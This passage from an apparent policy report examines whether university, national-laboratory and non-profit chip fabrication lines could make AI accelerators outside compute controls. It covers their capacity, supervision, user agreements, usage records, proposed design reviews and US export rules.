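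The chips would also have to read the weights from memory, at about 20 gigabytes a second for 16-bit weights. If each chip received data through 16 pins, reading at that rate would take about 1,000 chips, or three wafers. The machine would draw about 500 watts, and the builder would have to buy the memory. The project would be large and awkward but not absurd.

Ordinary phones can already run models of this size, so, as with simple controllers, nobody would make these chips unless a rule had locked down the processors on sale. Training a model is much harder than running a finished one. The same 1,000 chips would take about 33 years to train this model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, even if they never had to wait for data.

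Better software could, over time, reduce the number of wafers a cleanroom would have to make. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with a given amount of computation are quickly becoming more capable. If a dangerous system needed a tenth of the hardware it needs today, a cleanroom would have to make a tenth as many wafers. Their proposed limit for unmonitored sites is 16 H100-equivalents. Matching that would take about 400,000 wafers of the simple 3-micrometre chips, or 800 years of production at Rochester's old rate.

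### AI chips that universities have designed

Universities design AI chips, but foundries make nearly all the large ones. ETH Zurich and the University of Bologna designed Occamy, an accelerator with two stacks of high-bandwidth memory and 432 small processor cores spread across two dies. Of the university chips mentioned here, its layout is the closest to an H100's. GlobalFoundries made the dies on a 12-nanometre process, and a commercial supplier provided the memory.

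A foundry also made Stanford's three-dimensional AI chip. In 2022, a team including researchers from Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, reported NeuRRAM, an analogue AI chip with memory cells on top of 130-nanometre silicon transistors. Those transistors also appear to have come from a foundry. So even the analogue approach, where a university's skill with materials matters most, has relied on much finer transistors than those reported from university lines.

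The best example of a chip that researchers apparently made in their own laboratory is a small tensor processor that a Peking University team described in 2024. Google's TPU is built around the same type of circuit. The Peking chip has 3,000 carbon-nanotube transistors, while an H100 has about 27 million times as many. The chip multiplies 2-bit numbers, and it helped a simple model recognise handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy.

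## Research lines close to industry: Albany, the national laboratories and MOSIS 2.0

A few non-commercial lines in the United States make far finer transistors than the university processes described so far. The most advanced is at Albany NanoTech, a research complex in New York State. Sandia National Laboratories and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, both federally funded, make complete CMOS circuits for the US government. Two newer programmes bring ordinary university cleanrooms closer to this level. MOSIS 2.0 connects cleanrooms in southern California with each other and with defence companies' factories, and NIST supplies universities with foundry-made wafers to build on.

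### Albany NanoTech

Albany's line uses wafers 300 millimetres across, the size leading factories use. NY Creates, a non-profit formed in 2019, owns and operates the complex. Hornbeck (2026), in *SCREEN opens first US semiconductor R&D centre at Albany NanoTech*, describes NY Creates as a state-backed organisation that runs shared cleanrooms for industry and academic partners. The complex had 135,000 square feet of 300-millimetre cleanroom in late 2024, about ten times what Shanghai Jiao Tong University recently added, according to CSIS's *Albany NanoTech’s Potential to Support the National Semiconductor Technology Center*. A new building, NanoFab Reflection, adds about 50,000 square feet.

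CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains that companies prefer dealing with a non-profit to dealing with a university because a university's rules on investment and staffing slow its decisions. A safeguard that relied on university rules might therefore not apply to Albany.

Around 2010, the college that then ran the cleanroom offered outside researchers a complete 65-nanometre CMOS process. Liehr describes it in *Semiconductor research and development options for rapid commercialization* as an industry-standard, low-power process with nine layers of copper wiring. It was about two generations behind the best factories of the time. Several designs could share a wafer to keep the cost down, and the college was willing to consider materials that most factories ban, including graphene. The college also offered low-volume production for early users. It is unclear whether outsiders can still order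 the process.

Albany already had two extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines then. One, a small exposure tool for testing resists, printed more than 2,000 wafers in less than a year. A test exposure prints one pattern into a film and leaves no working transistors, so the wafer count is a poor measure of chip production. Liehr writes that staff of the college and of SEMATECH, an industry research group, did all the printing and wafer processing and could send users the data.

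The newest machine is ASML's EXE:5200B, which uses wider-angle optics to print finer features than standard EUV. CSIS puts its price at about $400 million. *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026) reports that the centre built around it opened on 30 November 2026. The first wafers had gone through the machine by then, but it still had to pass its qualification tests, which the governor's office expected to take a few more days. After that, industry partners can use it to test materials and develop processes. New York State is paying $1 billion towards the project and companies $9 billion. In April, NY Creates said that its standard EUV equipment was already open to industry.

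People mostly get into Albany through a partnership or a lease. ASML, Tokyo Electron, IBM, Applied Materials and Micron are all partners in the EUV centre, and IBM leases more than 70,000 square feet of offices and laboratories. Project teams typically include engineers and scientists, staff on loan from the companies involved, and professors and students from nearby universities. Xanadu, a Canadian quantum-computing start-up, has leased space since 2024, and NY Creates makes wafers of light-based chips to Xanadu's designs. According to NY Creates, Xanadu said in August 2026 that it had received 100 of these wafers by the start of the previous quarter and that the total had since grown to 150.

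Albany mainly produces manufacturing methods and people who know how to use them. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, sent about 150 engineers there in 2023 to develop a 2-nanometre process with IBM. They worked as a single team with IBM's engineers for two years, and Rapidus plans to start mass production in Japan in 2027. Its factory will be a commercial foundry, which a rule on chip-makers could cover if Japan adopted it. But engineers can also take manufacturing settings they learned at a non-profit out of the country.

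### Could Albany make an AI accelerator?

NY Creates says that Albany has a complete process flow down to the "5-7nm device node". The H100's 4N process is a refined version of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, so Albany has worked at about the same generation. EUV machines also remove the worst obstacle facing a university, which is that an electron beam needs days or weeks to pattern each die.

Yield would still be poor. At the 1.7% estimated earlier for an H100-sized die with spare blocks, a 300-millimetre wafer would give about one working die. The true yield could be much lower, because a research flow may have made only test structures and small circuits. The maker would also need a design, a full set of masks, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

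Even so, Albany is the only facility discussed here that could plausibly make an H100-class die. Doing so secretly would be difficult because engineers from several competing companies share the site and its tools. An open project, however, would attract no suspicion. IBM has run an AI hardware centre there since 2019, with a $2 billion commitment, and the centre's work includes building prototypes. Anyone watching for unsanctioned accelerators at Albany would therefore have to distinguish them from sanctioned AI chips.

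### Sandia and Lincoln Laboratory

Sandia's MESA complex makes chips for US nuclear weapons. It has a silicon line that uses 200-millimetre wafers and a line for compound semiconductors, such as gallium nitride, that uses 100-millimetre wafers. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rad-Hard Electronics and Trusted Services* says that the silicon line concentrates on radiation-hardened CMOS, circuits built to keep working when exposed to radiation. Few commercial customers need chips that can survive a nuclear explosion, so the government keeps its own source.

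Sandia's main process, CMOS7, has 350-nanometre features, 24 masks and five layers of metal. Industry reached that size in about 1995, but it still suits Sandia's work. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2023), larger transistors match each other better, leak less current, work at higher voltages and better withstand shock, radiation and temperature changes. These qualities matter more than speed in a weapon that may sit in storage for decades.

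MESA's published output is small by commercial standards. One presentation by Sandia National Laboratories reports about 300,000 parts across 44 products, 13 of them CMOS7 chips. Before it switched to 200-millimetre wafers, the silicon line started about 1,000 wafers a year, twice as many as Rochester's student factory in 1995.

At 350 nanometres, a processor as complex as Intel's 8086 would fit easily in 2 square millimetres, including its contacts. At 1 defect per square centimetre, one 200-millimetre wafer would then give about 15,000 working processors, and a thousand wafers about 15 million. A single wafer from a line like this would be plenty for someone who wanted substitute controllers for locks or drones.

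Outside customers can use the line in three ways, according to Sandia National Laboratories. They can put a design on a shared wafer, order a small production run, or buy a partly finished array of transistors and specify only some of the connections. The last option is the quickest and resembles Rochester's gate arrays.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in Massachusetts, works mainly on defence technology. Its Microelectronics Laboratory makes 90-nanometre CMOS on 200-millimetre wafers, a process that industry introduced in about 2003. The facility has more than 100 process tools and runs 24 hours a day, five days a week, but doesn't appear to publish how many wafers it makes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Microelectronics Laboratory* calls the facility the country's only non-commercial silicon line that can print 100-nanometre features with light. Albany seems to be a clear counterexample, unless MIT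 Lincoln Laboratory regards Albany as commercial.

Lincoln specialises in changing its process to suit a particular circuit, which a foundry would rarely do for a small order. Its staff may develop a whole process flow for a client or grow a single layer. Some versions of its CMOS process are for very-low-power circuits, and others are for radio chips. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2024) says outsiders can use the line through a test agreement.

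When a process at Lincoln is ready for larger volumes, it can move to a foundry. MIT News' *Lincoln Laboratory transfers integrated circuit process to industry* reports that the laboratory began transferring its radiation-resistant 90-nanometre process to SkyWater in 2020. SkyWater now sells a 90-nanometre process of the same type, according to its *Rad-Hard*. MIT's nanotube transistors also moved to a commercial plant.

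### What government control covers

Sandia and Lincoln sell very little on the open market, so a law written for commercial chip-makers could easily miss them. But they are among the most closely supervised lines in the country, unlike a campus where two users can work alone at three in the morning. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, has accredited both as "Trusted" suppliers, a status for organisations that can handle sensitive government chips securely. Lincoln's accreditation covers design as well as fabrication, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Fully Depleted Silicon-on-Insulator CMOS*. Sandia makes its radiation-hardened products under the US arms-export regulations, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Capabilities Overview* lists limited-access processing among its services.

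This supervision mostly protects the customer. It is meant to stop spies from copying a design or saboteurs from altering one, and to ensure that the government gets the chip it ordered. It does not address whether a processor checks the safety of the programs it runs. If Congress required such checks, though, the agencies would already have the staff, records and access controls to enforce the requirement at these laboratories, whereas most universities would have to create them.

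The government both supervises Sandia and Lincoln and is their main customer, which is the weak point in their oversight. It could exempt its own chips from a rule it imposed on everyone else and have them made there. Both lines are under firm national control but almost closed to international inspectors, because much of what they make is for weapons. Albany is more open to outsiders, since Japanese and Canadian companies work there, but its owner answers mainly to New York State and its industrial partners.

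### Linking university cleanrooms: MOSIS 2.0

The Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California (USC) launched the original MOSIS in 1981 with DARPA support. It combined designs from many customers on shared wafers and sent the wafers to a factory, so people could design a chip without knowing how to fabricate one. Gruet writes in *MOSIS 2.0 Revives a Legacy* that designers could email their designs and get circuits back in six to eight weeks, often for a few hundred dollars.

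MOSIS 2.0 adds fabrication in university cleanrooms and company factories. Its *Nanofab Prototyping* lists cleanrooms at seven southern Californian universities: USC, Caltech and the University of California's campuses at Irvine, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego and Santa Barbara. It also lists factories belonging to three companies that do defence work: Northrop Grumman, Teledyne and HRL Laboratories. Customers can still use the service to have silicon chips made at commercial foundries, including TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

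Each customer works with an engineer from the service's team, some members of which are based at the partner organisations. A customer may bring a finished design or only an idea. The engineer helps choose the material and process, finds suitable machines, oversees the fabrication and arranges quality checks at each critical step. Lee (2024), in *The vision of MOSIS 2.0*, quotes a manager who compares this support to "white glove service".

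#### What linking adds in capacity

The full network has more than 350 tools. MOSIS 2.0 says it can support work on wafers from 100 to 300 millimetres across, but its process tables stop at 200, so the largest wafers probably go to the commercial foundries. The features below 7 nanometres that it advertises are probably made there too.

The university cleanrooms and defence factories are strongest in compound semiconductors, which suit radar and radio equipment. The service's examples include gallium-nitride transistors, pressure sensors and probes for recording from the brain. Northrop Grumman offers university researchers a radiation-hardened CMOS process through a design competition whose deadline was 23 November 2026. However, the process has 0.8-micrometre features, a size industry reached in about 1990. The 350 tools therefore add much less digital chip-making capacity than one would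 expect from their number.

Moving processes between cleanrooms could matter more in the long run. Universities often need several attempts to reproduce a step that works elsewhere. MOSIS 2.0 and the company PDF Solutions collect data from past runs and use it to predict the right settings for another machine. In one trial, engineers moved an etching step from Santa Barbara to USC in a single attempt, and the results at the two sites differed by 5%. Harrison, in *California DREAMS Showcases Semiconductor Impact on the National Stage*, reports that such a transfer used to take ten experimental runs.

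That is impressive for one etching step, but a CMOS flow has dozens. If each of 40 steps had a 90% chance of transferring at the first attempt, the chance that the whole flow would transfer would be about 1.5%. However, engineers would have to fix only the four or so steps that failed, which is much better than repeating all 40 steps ten times. If the method works for whole flows, trial and error will be a weaker barrier to newcomers than it is now.

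#### What linking adds in scrutiny

If a company splits a project between two universities through MOSIS 2.0, each university sees only its own half, but one engineer sees both and has to understand the process well enough to make it work. The central service should also have records of the customer, the design files and each wafer's route.

However, this engineer is there to help the customer succeed, not to judge what the chip is for, and the service's public description doesn't mention any review of a chip's purpose. A customer who disliked the attention could also bypass the service and use the same university cleanrooms as an ordinary external user. Inexperienced groups need the engineer most, so the engineer would probably encounter them and miss the most capable groups.

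CA DREAMS's *MOSIS 2.0* says that the network also has pre-negotiated legal terms. These save customers time, but university staff may have fewer chances to review a project before it starts.

Semiconductor Today's *California DREAMS and Pacific Northwest AI Hub unite* reported on 26 November 2026 that the hub behind MOSIS 2.0 was merging with a Stanford-led hub for AI hardware. The combined organisation connects ten university cleanrooms, with Stanford, Berkeley and Davis joining the original seven. Stanford's group specialises in adding new materials and devices to ordinary CMOS, an approach used in several of the university AI chips described earlier. USC, which will lead the merged hub, has experience with classified and export-controlled research, so at least some of its staff know how to handle sensitive projects.

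#### Who pays

MOSIS 2.0 is part of the Microelectronics Commons, a network of regional hubs that the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, set up to turn laboratory research into products. UC San Diego reported that the department expected to spend $2 billion on the programme between 2023 and 2027. In December 2024 the southern Californian hub received another $27 million for equipment, operations and the MOSIS 2.0 engineering team (Lee, 2024, *USC’s CA DREAMS Hub secures additional $27 million in DoD funding*). Two Northrop Grumman projects within the hub, both on radio and radar chips, had $62 million between them by February 2026.

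The service is supposed to pay for itself by 2028. All About Circuits reports a revenue target of $20 million a year. The original MOSIS supported itself for 40 years, but at its peak it filled about 3,000 orders a year and took in no more than $10 million. By early 2026 the new service had dealt with 200 to 300 customers, and it expected to send 50 to 100 designs for manufacture that year. To reach its target it will need many more orders or much larger ones, and because it depends on fees, it has a reason to avoid questions that might put customers off.

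The Pentagon's influence may therefore be strongest now, while it is funding MOSIS 2.0. If the department wanted the program to ask users what each chip was for, it could make that a condition of the next grant. After 2028 it might have to rely on its position as a customer, or on legislation.

### Foundry transistors with a university layer on top

NIST's Nanotechnology Xccelerator addresses the limits of university cleanrooms differently, by giving researchers wafers that already have good transistors on them. SkyWater makes the wafers with a 130-nanometre CMOS process and stops after four of the usual five metal layers. It polishes the surface flat and leaves small tungsten contacts exposed, so that a university can add its own devices on top and connect them to the silicon underneath.

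NIST's *The Nanotechnology Xccelerator* describes what makes this possible. The 200-millimetre wafers carry alignment marks for several makes of stepper and for electron-beam writers. A laboratory with smaller machines can have the wafer cut to 150 or 100 millimetres, or into small pieces. Licences from Google, SkyWater and the design-software company Cadence allow academics to share the chips. Fourteen lead researchers from ten institutions contributed 30 designs, including arrays for testing new kinds of memory, amplifiers for biological sensors and single transistors. SkyWater accepted the designs for production in early 2024.

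The difficult part happens in a commercial plant, which matters for oversight because SkyWater knows what it is printing and could refuse a design or add a required check to the silicon. Universities may also ask questions before a design leaves. Georgia Tech, for example, uses its *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication* to ask researchers whether a design is for military use and whether encryption or export controls apply to it.

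SkyWater can't inspect what a university adds afterwards. The memory arrays, for example, have much the same structure as NeuRRAM, the analogue AI chip described earlier. The silicon for such a chip might look to a foundry like a test array for materials research, because the AI model's weights go into the layer above. The chip would be far too small to replace an H100, but a check on the silicon alone might not reveal its purpose.

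One of the 30 designs goes further and leaves the wiring to the user. It is an array for teaching analogue circuit design, and a student can turn it into a circuit of 6,000 transistors in as little as 24 hours, with one round of lithography on a laser writer. That is three times as many transistors as Rochester's largest reported gate array has. SkyWater would ship the same array whatever circuit the student planned to make. A built-in check would also be hard to add, because the array has no fixed function until someone connects the transistors.

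### Ranking the lines

The table lists the lines by the complexity of the CMOS they offer outsiders, with the most complex first. The wafer numbers extend the earlier estimate for matching an H100's arithmetic with simpler chips, adjusted for the larger wafers. They assume 1 defect per square centimetre and that storage and control take up the same share of each chip as in the H100. They exclude external memory and packaging.

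| Line | CMOS process | Wafer | Wafers per H100-equivalent | Rank by volume | Rank by supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albany NanoTech | 65 nm in about 2010; 5 to 7 nm in research | 300 mm | 3 or 4, at 65 nm | 1 | 4 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | 90 nm | 200 mm | About 20 | 3 | 2 |
| NIST Xccelerator | 130 nm, made by SkyWater | 200 mm | About 60, if the designs were suitable | 5 | 5 |
| Sandia MESA | 350 nm | 200 mm | About 1,200 | 2 | 1 |
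| MOSIS 2.0, without its commercial foundries | 800 nm, at Northrop Grumman | Unpublished | About 15,000, if 200 mm | 4 | 3 |

The order by complexity is fairly secure, but the order by volume is partly a guess because only Sandia has a published number of wafer starts. Albany almost certainly has the greatest capacity, given the size of its cleanroom and the 150 wafers it supplied to one start-up. Lincoln's round-the-clock shifts suggest a higher CMOS output than the MOSIS 2.0 cleanrooms could manage. The Xccelerator comes last because it is a pilot programme, although SkyWater could produce many more wafers if NIST paid for them.

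Albany would need about 55 wafers at 65 nanometres to match the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow at an unmonitored site, about a third of the number it has made for Xanadu. Xanadu's light-based chips take fewer steps to make than a processor, so the comparison somewhat overstates Albany's capacity, but low output would not be much of an obstacle there. At Sandia, even one H100-equivalent would take more than a year of production at its old rate of 1,000 wafers a year.

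Sandia and Lincoln rank highest on supervision because of their accreditation and access controls. MOSIS 2.0 is third because an engineer follows every project. Albany is fourth, though it might deserve to be higher because many people there would notice an unusual project. However, tenants bring their own engineers, and NY Creates doesn't appear to publish any rule about reviewing what a partner's chip is for. The Xccelerator is last because SkyWater's control ends when the wafers leave the factory, after which only the rules of the receiving university cleanroom apply.

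## User agreements and laboratory records

A company that wants to use a university cleanroom signs an agreement with the university, and its staff then work under the laboratory's manual. Apart from general law, these two documents contain most of the rules outsiders have to follow. Stanford publishes both for its cleanroom, the Stanford Nanofabrication Facility, which sells access to almost anyone with a research project and a way to pay. The Molecular Foundry, a US Department of Energy nanoscience centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), provides most of its access free, but researchers have to compete for it.

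### Joining Stanford's cleanroom

Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *SNF General Cleanroom Manual* opens membership to people from any academic, government or private organisation. Members may do almost any research and development, including making prototypes, but may not produce devices for sale. The ban doesn't limit how many chips they can make for research.

Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *Service Center Agreement* (2019) requires a company to describe its planned use of the cleanroom for staff to review and approve, and to tell them about any significant change. The form has boxes for research that involves people, animals or biohazards, but none for electronics. Research in the listed categories can't start until a specialist board or the safety office has cleared it. Stanford may have revised the form since September 2025, when it began merging the cleanroom with a sister facility.

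Stanford also bars companies from using the cleanroom to develop materials for military systems or missiles. Staff have to know something about a project's purpose to apply this rule. It is therefore the closest Stanford comes to asking what a chip is for, but it would allow a processor for civilian use.

Each person then needs Stanford's authorisation, which "may include" a badge, health screening and a background check. The form doesn't specify who gets a background check. The company must report at once when an employee leaves, and that person loses access.

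The sister facility, the Stanford Nano Shared Facilities (SNSF), has a similar process. According to nano@stanford's *External Users SNSF*, the organisation files a request, signs the agreement, sends a purchase order and pays a retainer. Each user then gets an account, takes an online safety course and trains on each instrument. The whole set-up takes about 15 working days, according to nano@stanford's *SNSF External User FAQs*. Staff can raise the retainer to cover three months of average use, because a company may run up another month of charges before it pays the last bill.

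### Materials, machines and hours

New users of the cleanroom tour the building and learn about its chemicals, gases and alarms. After that, the strictest control is on what they bring in. A committee of senior engineers and volunteer users must approve every new material and every unusual use of a familiar one. According to Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *Overview and Mission*, the committee considers whether a request could harm anyone's health and whether it could damage the equipment or other people's work. The risk to equipment and work is mainly contamination, such as gold left in a shared furnace.

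In February 2020, for example, a group asked to bring in indium selenide, another crystal that forms atomically thin sheets. Stanford Nanofabrication Facility's *InSe into SNF* (2020) records the committee's approval, on condition that the group collect its waste separately, and lists a resist spinner, a pattern writer, a metal coater and an etcher. A reader could guess that the group planned to put metal contacts on the crystal, but not what device it would make or how many.

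Staff train each user on each machine. Since February 2024, Stanford has run the cleanroom on NEMO, NIST's laboratory software, which lets only trained users switch a machine on. Users can normally book up to a week ahead. Some machines have a maximum booking length, and the manual gives two hours during the working day as an example.

Users pay nothing to be in the cleanroom. Charges start when a user switches a machine on and stop when they switch it off, so the billing data show which machines someone used and for how long.

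The cleanroom is open day and night except during the university's winter closure. Nobody may work without a "buddy". For dangerous tasks, such as pouring acid baths, the buddy must be within earshot. For other work, the buddy can be elsewhere in the building or, in some cases, off site. Staff don't have to be present, since the buddy rule is meant to get help to someone who has had an accident. Cameras record throughout the laboratories for safety, security and remote training.

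### Competing for time at the Molecular Foundry

Researchers who want to use the Molecular Foundry first submit a proposal. The Foundry checks it for feasibility and safety, and outside experts then review it, according to the Foundry's *User Proposal Overview*. The experts meet twice a year to consider standard proposals, and the Foundry accepts as many of the top-rated ones as it has room for. Researchers who need only limited time on one or two instruments they already know can apply year-round and usually hear back within two to four weeks, according to the Foundry's *User Proposal Types*.

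Molecular Foundry's *Proposal Form Content Guide* sets out the scoring, which adds up to 60 points:

| Part of the proposal | Points | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and significance | 20 | Whether the work would advance its field and lead to good publications |
| Plan and timeline | 15 | Whether the applicants can finish within a year |
| Resources | 15 | Whether they need what the Foundry in particular can offer |
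| Experience | 10 | Whether they are ready to use the instruments efficiently |

The Foundry examines proposed work much more closely than Stanford does for a paying customer. Applicants must explain which work they will do at the Foundry and which at their home institution, and estimate how long each part will take. Anyone requesting enough machine time to make hundreds of wafers would have to justify it to experts who could give those hours to other proposals. But the experts judge proposals on scientific merit, and a novel AI chip could score very well.

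Identity checks are stricter too. Under the Molecular Foundry's *Site Access*, everyone who works on site needs a formal appointment as an affiliate of Berkeley Lab, and people who aren't US citizens must send a CV, a passport copy and visa papers. Users from Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria need permission from the Department of Energy and other agencies, which can take six months or longer and may never come. Berkeley Lab also expects staff who host foreign visitors to know its current list of sensitive subjects, according to its *Requirements and Policies Manual*. These checks exist for national security, but they depend mostly on who the visitor is. Export law governs the licences that some foreign nationals need.

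Before work starts, one member of the team fills in a second, more detailed safety questionnaire, which the Molecular Foundry's safety manager must approve. A staff scientist assigned to the project orients new arrivals, and staff give them access to each instrument's booking calendar once they have trained on it. *Working at the Foundry* forbids many operations when a user is alone outside normal hours. The project ends after a year, and a group that wants to continue must apply again.

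### The price of keeping results private

Most Molecular Foundry users pay nothing, unless a project needs an unusual amount of staff time or money. In return, they agree that anyone may publish and share the results. A company that wants to keep its results private needs a separate proprietary agreement for each project and has to pay the full cost. Its proposal must still pass peer review, and its own people do all the research. According to the Foundry, its staff may give technical help but "do not generate or review data".

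A company that pays for privacy therefore gets some privacy even from the Foundry's own staff. An overseer would know least about the users with the most commercial secrets, although the Foundry says nearly all of its projects are non-proprietary.

The Department of Energy uses a standard contract for this kind of work. A sister facility, the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL) in Washington State, calls its version the *Proprietary User Agreement*. The user pays the full estimated cost in advance and receives a monthly statement of actual costs. The smallest billing unit is an eight-hour shift. The user must mark confidential documents as proprietary and remove them by the end of the project, because the government gains unlimited rights over anything left behind. The user must also report each invention within six months and submit a final, non-proprietary description of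 the work.

Stanford has no equivalent arrangement. It charges companies whether or not they publish, and it makes no claim to inventions that are theirs alone. Companies can keep their results to themselves, but Stanford accepts no duty to keep a user's information confidential, and university policy bars the cleanroom's staff from signing secrecy agreements about work done there.

### Nobody checks what the circuit does

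Staff at Stanford approve a description of the planned use, and the Foundry's reviewers read about a project's goals, so both will often learn roughly what a user is making. But neither facility's published rules assign anyone to review a circuit's function. Neither facility asks for the circuit's layout as part of its review or has a standard for rejecting a processor because of the programs it could run.

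Other university sites seem to work similarly. Cornell users need an approved project proposal before they can apply for access, according to NNCI's *Cornell Nanoscale Science and Technology Facility (CNF)*. The University of Louisville's *MNTC Safety Training 2025* (2025) has users go through their process with a staff member. The staff member could easily ask what a chip is for but can choose not to, and a process review is normally about which steps are safe and likely to work.

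### What an inspector could learn from the records

If a future law let an inspector see every record these facilities keep, the inspector would learn a lot about how much work a user had done, but less about what that work produced.

| Record | Use in estimating production | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and project description | Identifies the user and the stated purpose | No layout and, at Stanford, no required number of wafers |
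| Bookings | Show planned machine time | People cancel or finish early |
| Tool log | Shows who ran which machine, when and for how long | Includes trials, repeats and idle time |
| Stockroom purchases | Can include the number of wafers bought | Test wafers count too |
| Materials requests and chemical inventory | Show unusual materials and the amounts of hazardous ones | Everyone shares the common chemicals |
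| Invoices | Show total spending and paid staff help | Prices don't rise in step with output |
| The user's own notes | Could show each step and the yield | They belong to the user |

The tool log is probably the most useful of these. Hours alone can't be turned into wafers, but an inspector who knew one group's process could set an upper limit on its output:

W = T × r / k

where W is the largest possible number of wafers, T the hours logged on a machine, r the wafers it can process in an hour and k the number of times each wafer has to go through it. Suppose a group used an etcher for 100 hours, and the machine handled six wafers an hour. If each wafer needed eight etches, the group could have finished at most 75 wafers. The inspector would repeat the sum for each machine and take the lowest answer.

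At the defect densities assumed earlier for Rochester's line, 75 100-millimetre wafers would give about 2,900 to 10,700 working processors the size of Intel's 8086. If the stockroom's records showed that the group had started with only 25, the range would fall to about 950 to 3,600. The real number would probably be much lower, since research groups spend many of their hours on tests and failed runs. The method could distinguish a few prototypes from a large batch, but it couldn't show whether a group had made 50 working chips or 500.

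The inspector would also need the process flow to know how many etches each wafer had. Stanford advises users to write down every detail of a run, but the notes belong to the users. At the Foundry, users are responsible for keeping their own data, and the facility guarantees to preserve it only until the project ends. An inspector who came a year after that might find the proposal, the contract and the payment records but no technical data.

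Large chips would be easier to spot. At the rate estimated earlier, an electron-beam writer would need 57 days (about 1,370 hours) to pattern 20 layers of a single H100-sized die. NW AI Hub's *Stanford University Fab Resources* reports that Stanford's shared facilities had nearly 1,400 users in 2023 and billed a little over 100,000 equipment hours, or just over 70 hours per user. One die would therefore take about 19 times the average user's annual hours, all on a machine that other people were waiting to use.

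Invoices would be a weaker guide to heavy use than tool logs. Stanford applies a "soft cap" to charges for cleanroom equipment, which presumably lowers the hourly rate once a user has spent a certain amount. If so, a group could double its machine time without doubling its bill. Invoices would still be a good way to find the largest users, whose tool logs an inspector could then examine.

Berkeley Lab's contracts office keeps every signed user agreement for a set period, under the lab's *Designated User Facility Agreements* (2021). Its shipping department handles parcels that leave the site. Staff check outgoing laboratory materials mainly for hazards, but the shipping paperwork might also help show when a batch of wafers left.

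A US inspector might be able to see data marked proprietary. In EMSL's contract, the government and the company that runs the laboratory promise not to disclose such data to anyone else, but another federal agency might count as part of the government. An inspector from an international body would probably need the user's consent or a new legal power.

### Adding a review of designs

One argument for a review is that most of the procedure already exists. Stanford does not let biohazardous research proceed until its safety office has seen the details, and it could do the same for certain circuits by adding a box to the form. Some universities already ask their researchers about a chip, as Georgia Tech does before a design goes to an outside foundry. A review would also fill the largest gap in the records, none of which reliably shows what a circuit does.

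Staff time need not be a serious obstacle to reviewing users. If each review took two hours, covering all 15,263 of NNCI's users in its final year would have needed about 15 full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 10.7% who gave their field as electronics would have needed fewer than two across the network, but would have missed people who make circuits and listed another field.

Delay would be a bigger problem for users. SNSF warns outsiders that changing its agreement adds at least one to two months, because people outside the facility have to review the changes. If a design review took that long, joining would take seven to twelve weeks instead of three. A large company could plan for this, but a start-up with a few months of money left might not survive it. Researchers also redraw their circuits as they learn what works, so requiring a review of every revision could delay the same project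 several times.

Universities are trying to simplify access. When nano@stanford announced the merger of its two facilities in 2025, it said the main aim was to improve life for researchers, partly by removing duplicate procedures and streamlining training. NNCI's sites had promised open access with as little burden as possible, and NSF asked for even lower barriers in its 2026 call for a successor network. Managers who have spent years cutting paperwork for these funders would have good reason to resist a new form, particularly if it came without funding.

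Confidentiality may be the hardest problem for a design review at Stanford. A company would have to show its layout to staff who aren't allowed to promise secrecy, and many companies would refuse and go elsewhere. The university would have to change its policy or send the designs to an outside reviewer who could sign a confidentiality agreement. A review would fit more easily at the Foundry because the Department of Energy's contract already protects marked documents, but the Foundry would have to start examining proprietary data, which it now leaves alone.

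Reviewers would also need a standard to apply. As long as no law requires a chip to check the programs it runs, they could record that a processor lacks such a check but would have no grounds for refusing the processor. Working out what 29,000 transistors do from their layout is slow, skilled work, and hard to justify if nobody can act on the result.

A short declaration would be a better first step. Users could state whether they are making a programmable processor or an AI accelerator, and how many wafers they plan to process. The form would take a few minutes to complete and reveal no trade secrets, and an inspector could later compare the planned number of wafers with the tool log. It might not require new legislation. Stanford's agreement already obliges users to meet reporting requirements from the cleanroom's funders, so NSF could require the declaration as a condition of a grant.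 The Department of Energy could add the same two questions to the Foundry's proposal form.

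## Export rules inside a shared cleanroom

Universities must follow US export law even if they don't check what a circuit does. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The EAR can make it illegal to send a wafer abroad, or even to explain certain things to a colleague at the next bench, without a licence.

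### The control list

The EAR apply to commodities, software and technology. Commodities are physical things, such as etching machines, wafers and finished chips. Technology is the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint, a manual or a table of machine settings. A chip and the instructions for making it therefore fall under different rules, even when the same person carries both out of the cleanroom.

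Electronics entries on BIS's Commerce Control List start with a 3, followed by a letter: A for devices such as chips, B for the equipment that makes them, D for software and E for technology. Entry 3B001, for chip-making equipment, has long included machines that write patterns directly with an electron beam 15 nanometres wide or less, so many university electron-beam writers are on the list. BIS expanded its controls on chip-making equipment in December 2024, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

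Exporting a listed item does not always require a licence. In *USA v. Shih*, the appeals judge Hurwitz (2024) explains that each entry on the control list has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up the destination on a chart and needs a licence if the chart marks that country for one of those reasons. The same machine might need a licence for China but not for Britain.

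Most items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own are called EAR99. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, even these can need a licence if the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted.

Powerful AI chips have their own entry, 3A090. A chip can qualify by scoring at least 4,800, where the score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The simple 3-micrometre chip in the earlier estimates would score about 0.002, so a machine built from 8.5 million of them could match an H100 even though every chip in it is far below the threshold.

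### Running a machine and learning how it works

Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is called a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. Berkeley Lab, which runs the Molecular Foundry, says a demonstration, a conversation or a site visit can count as a release.

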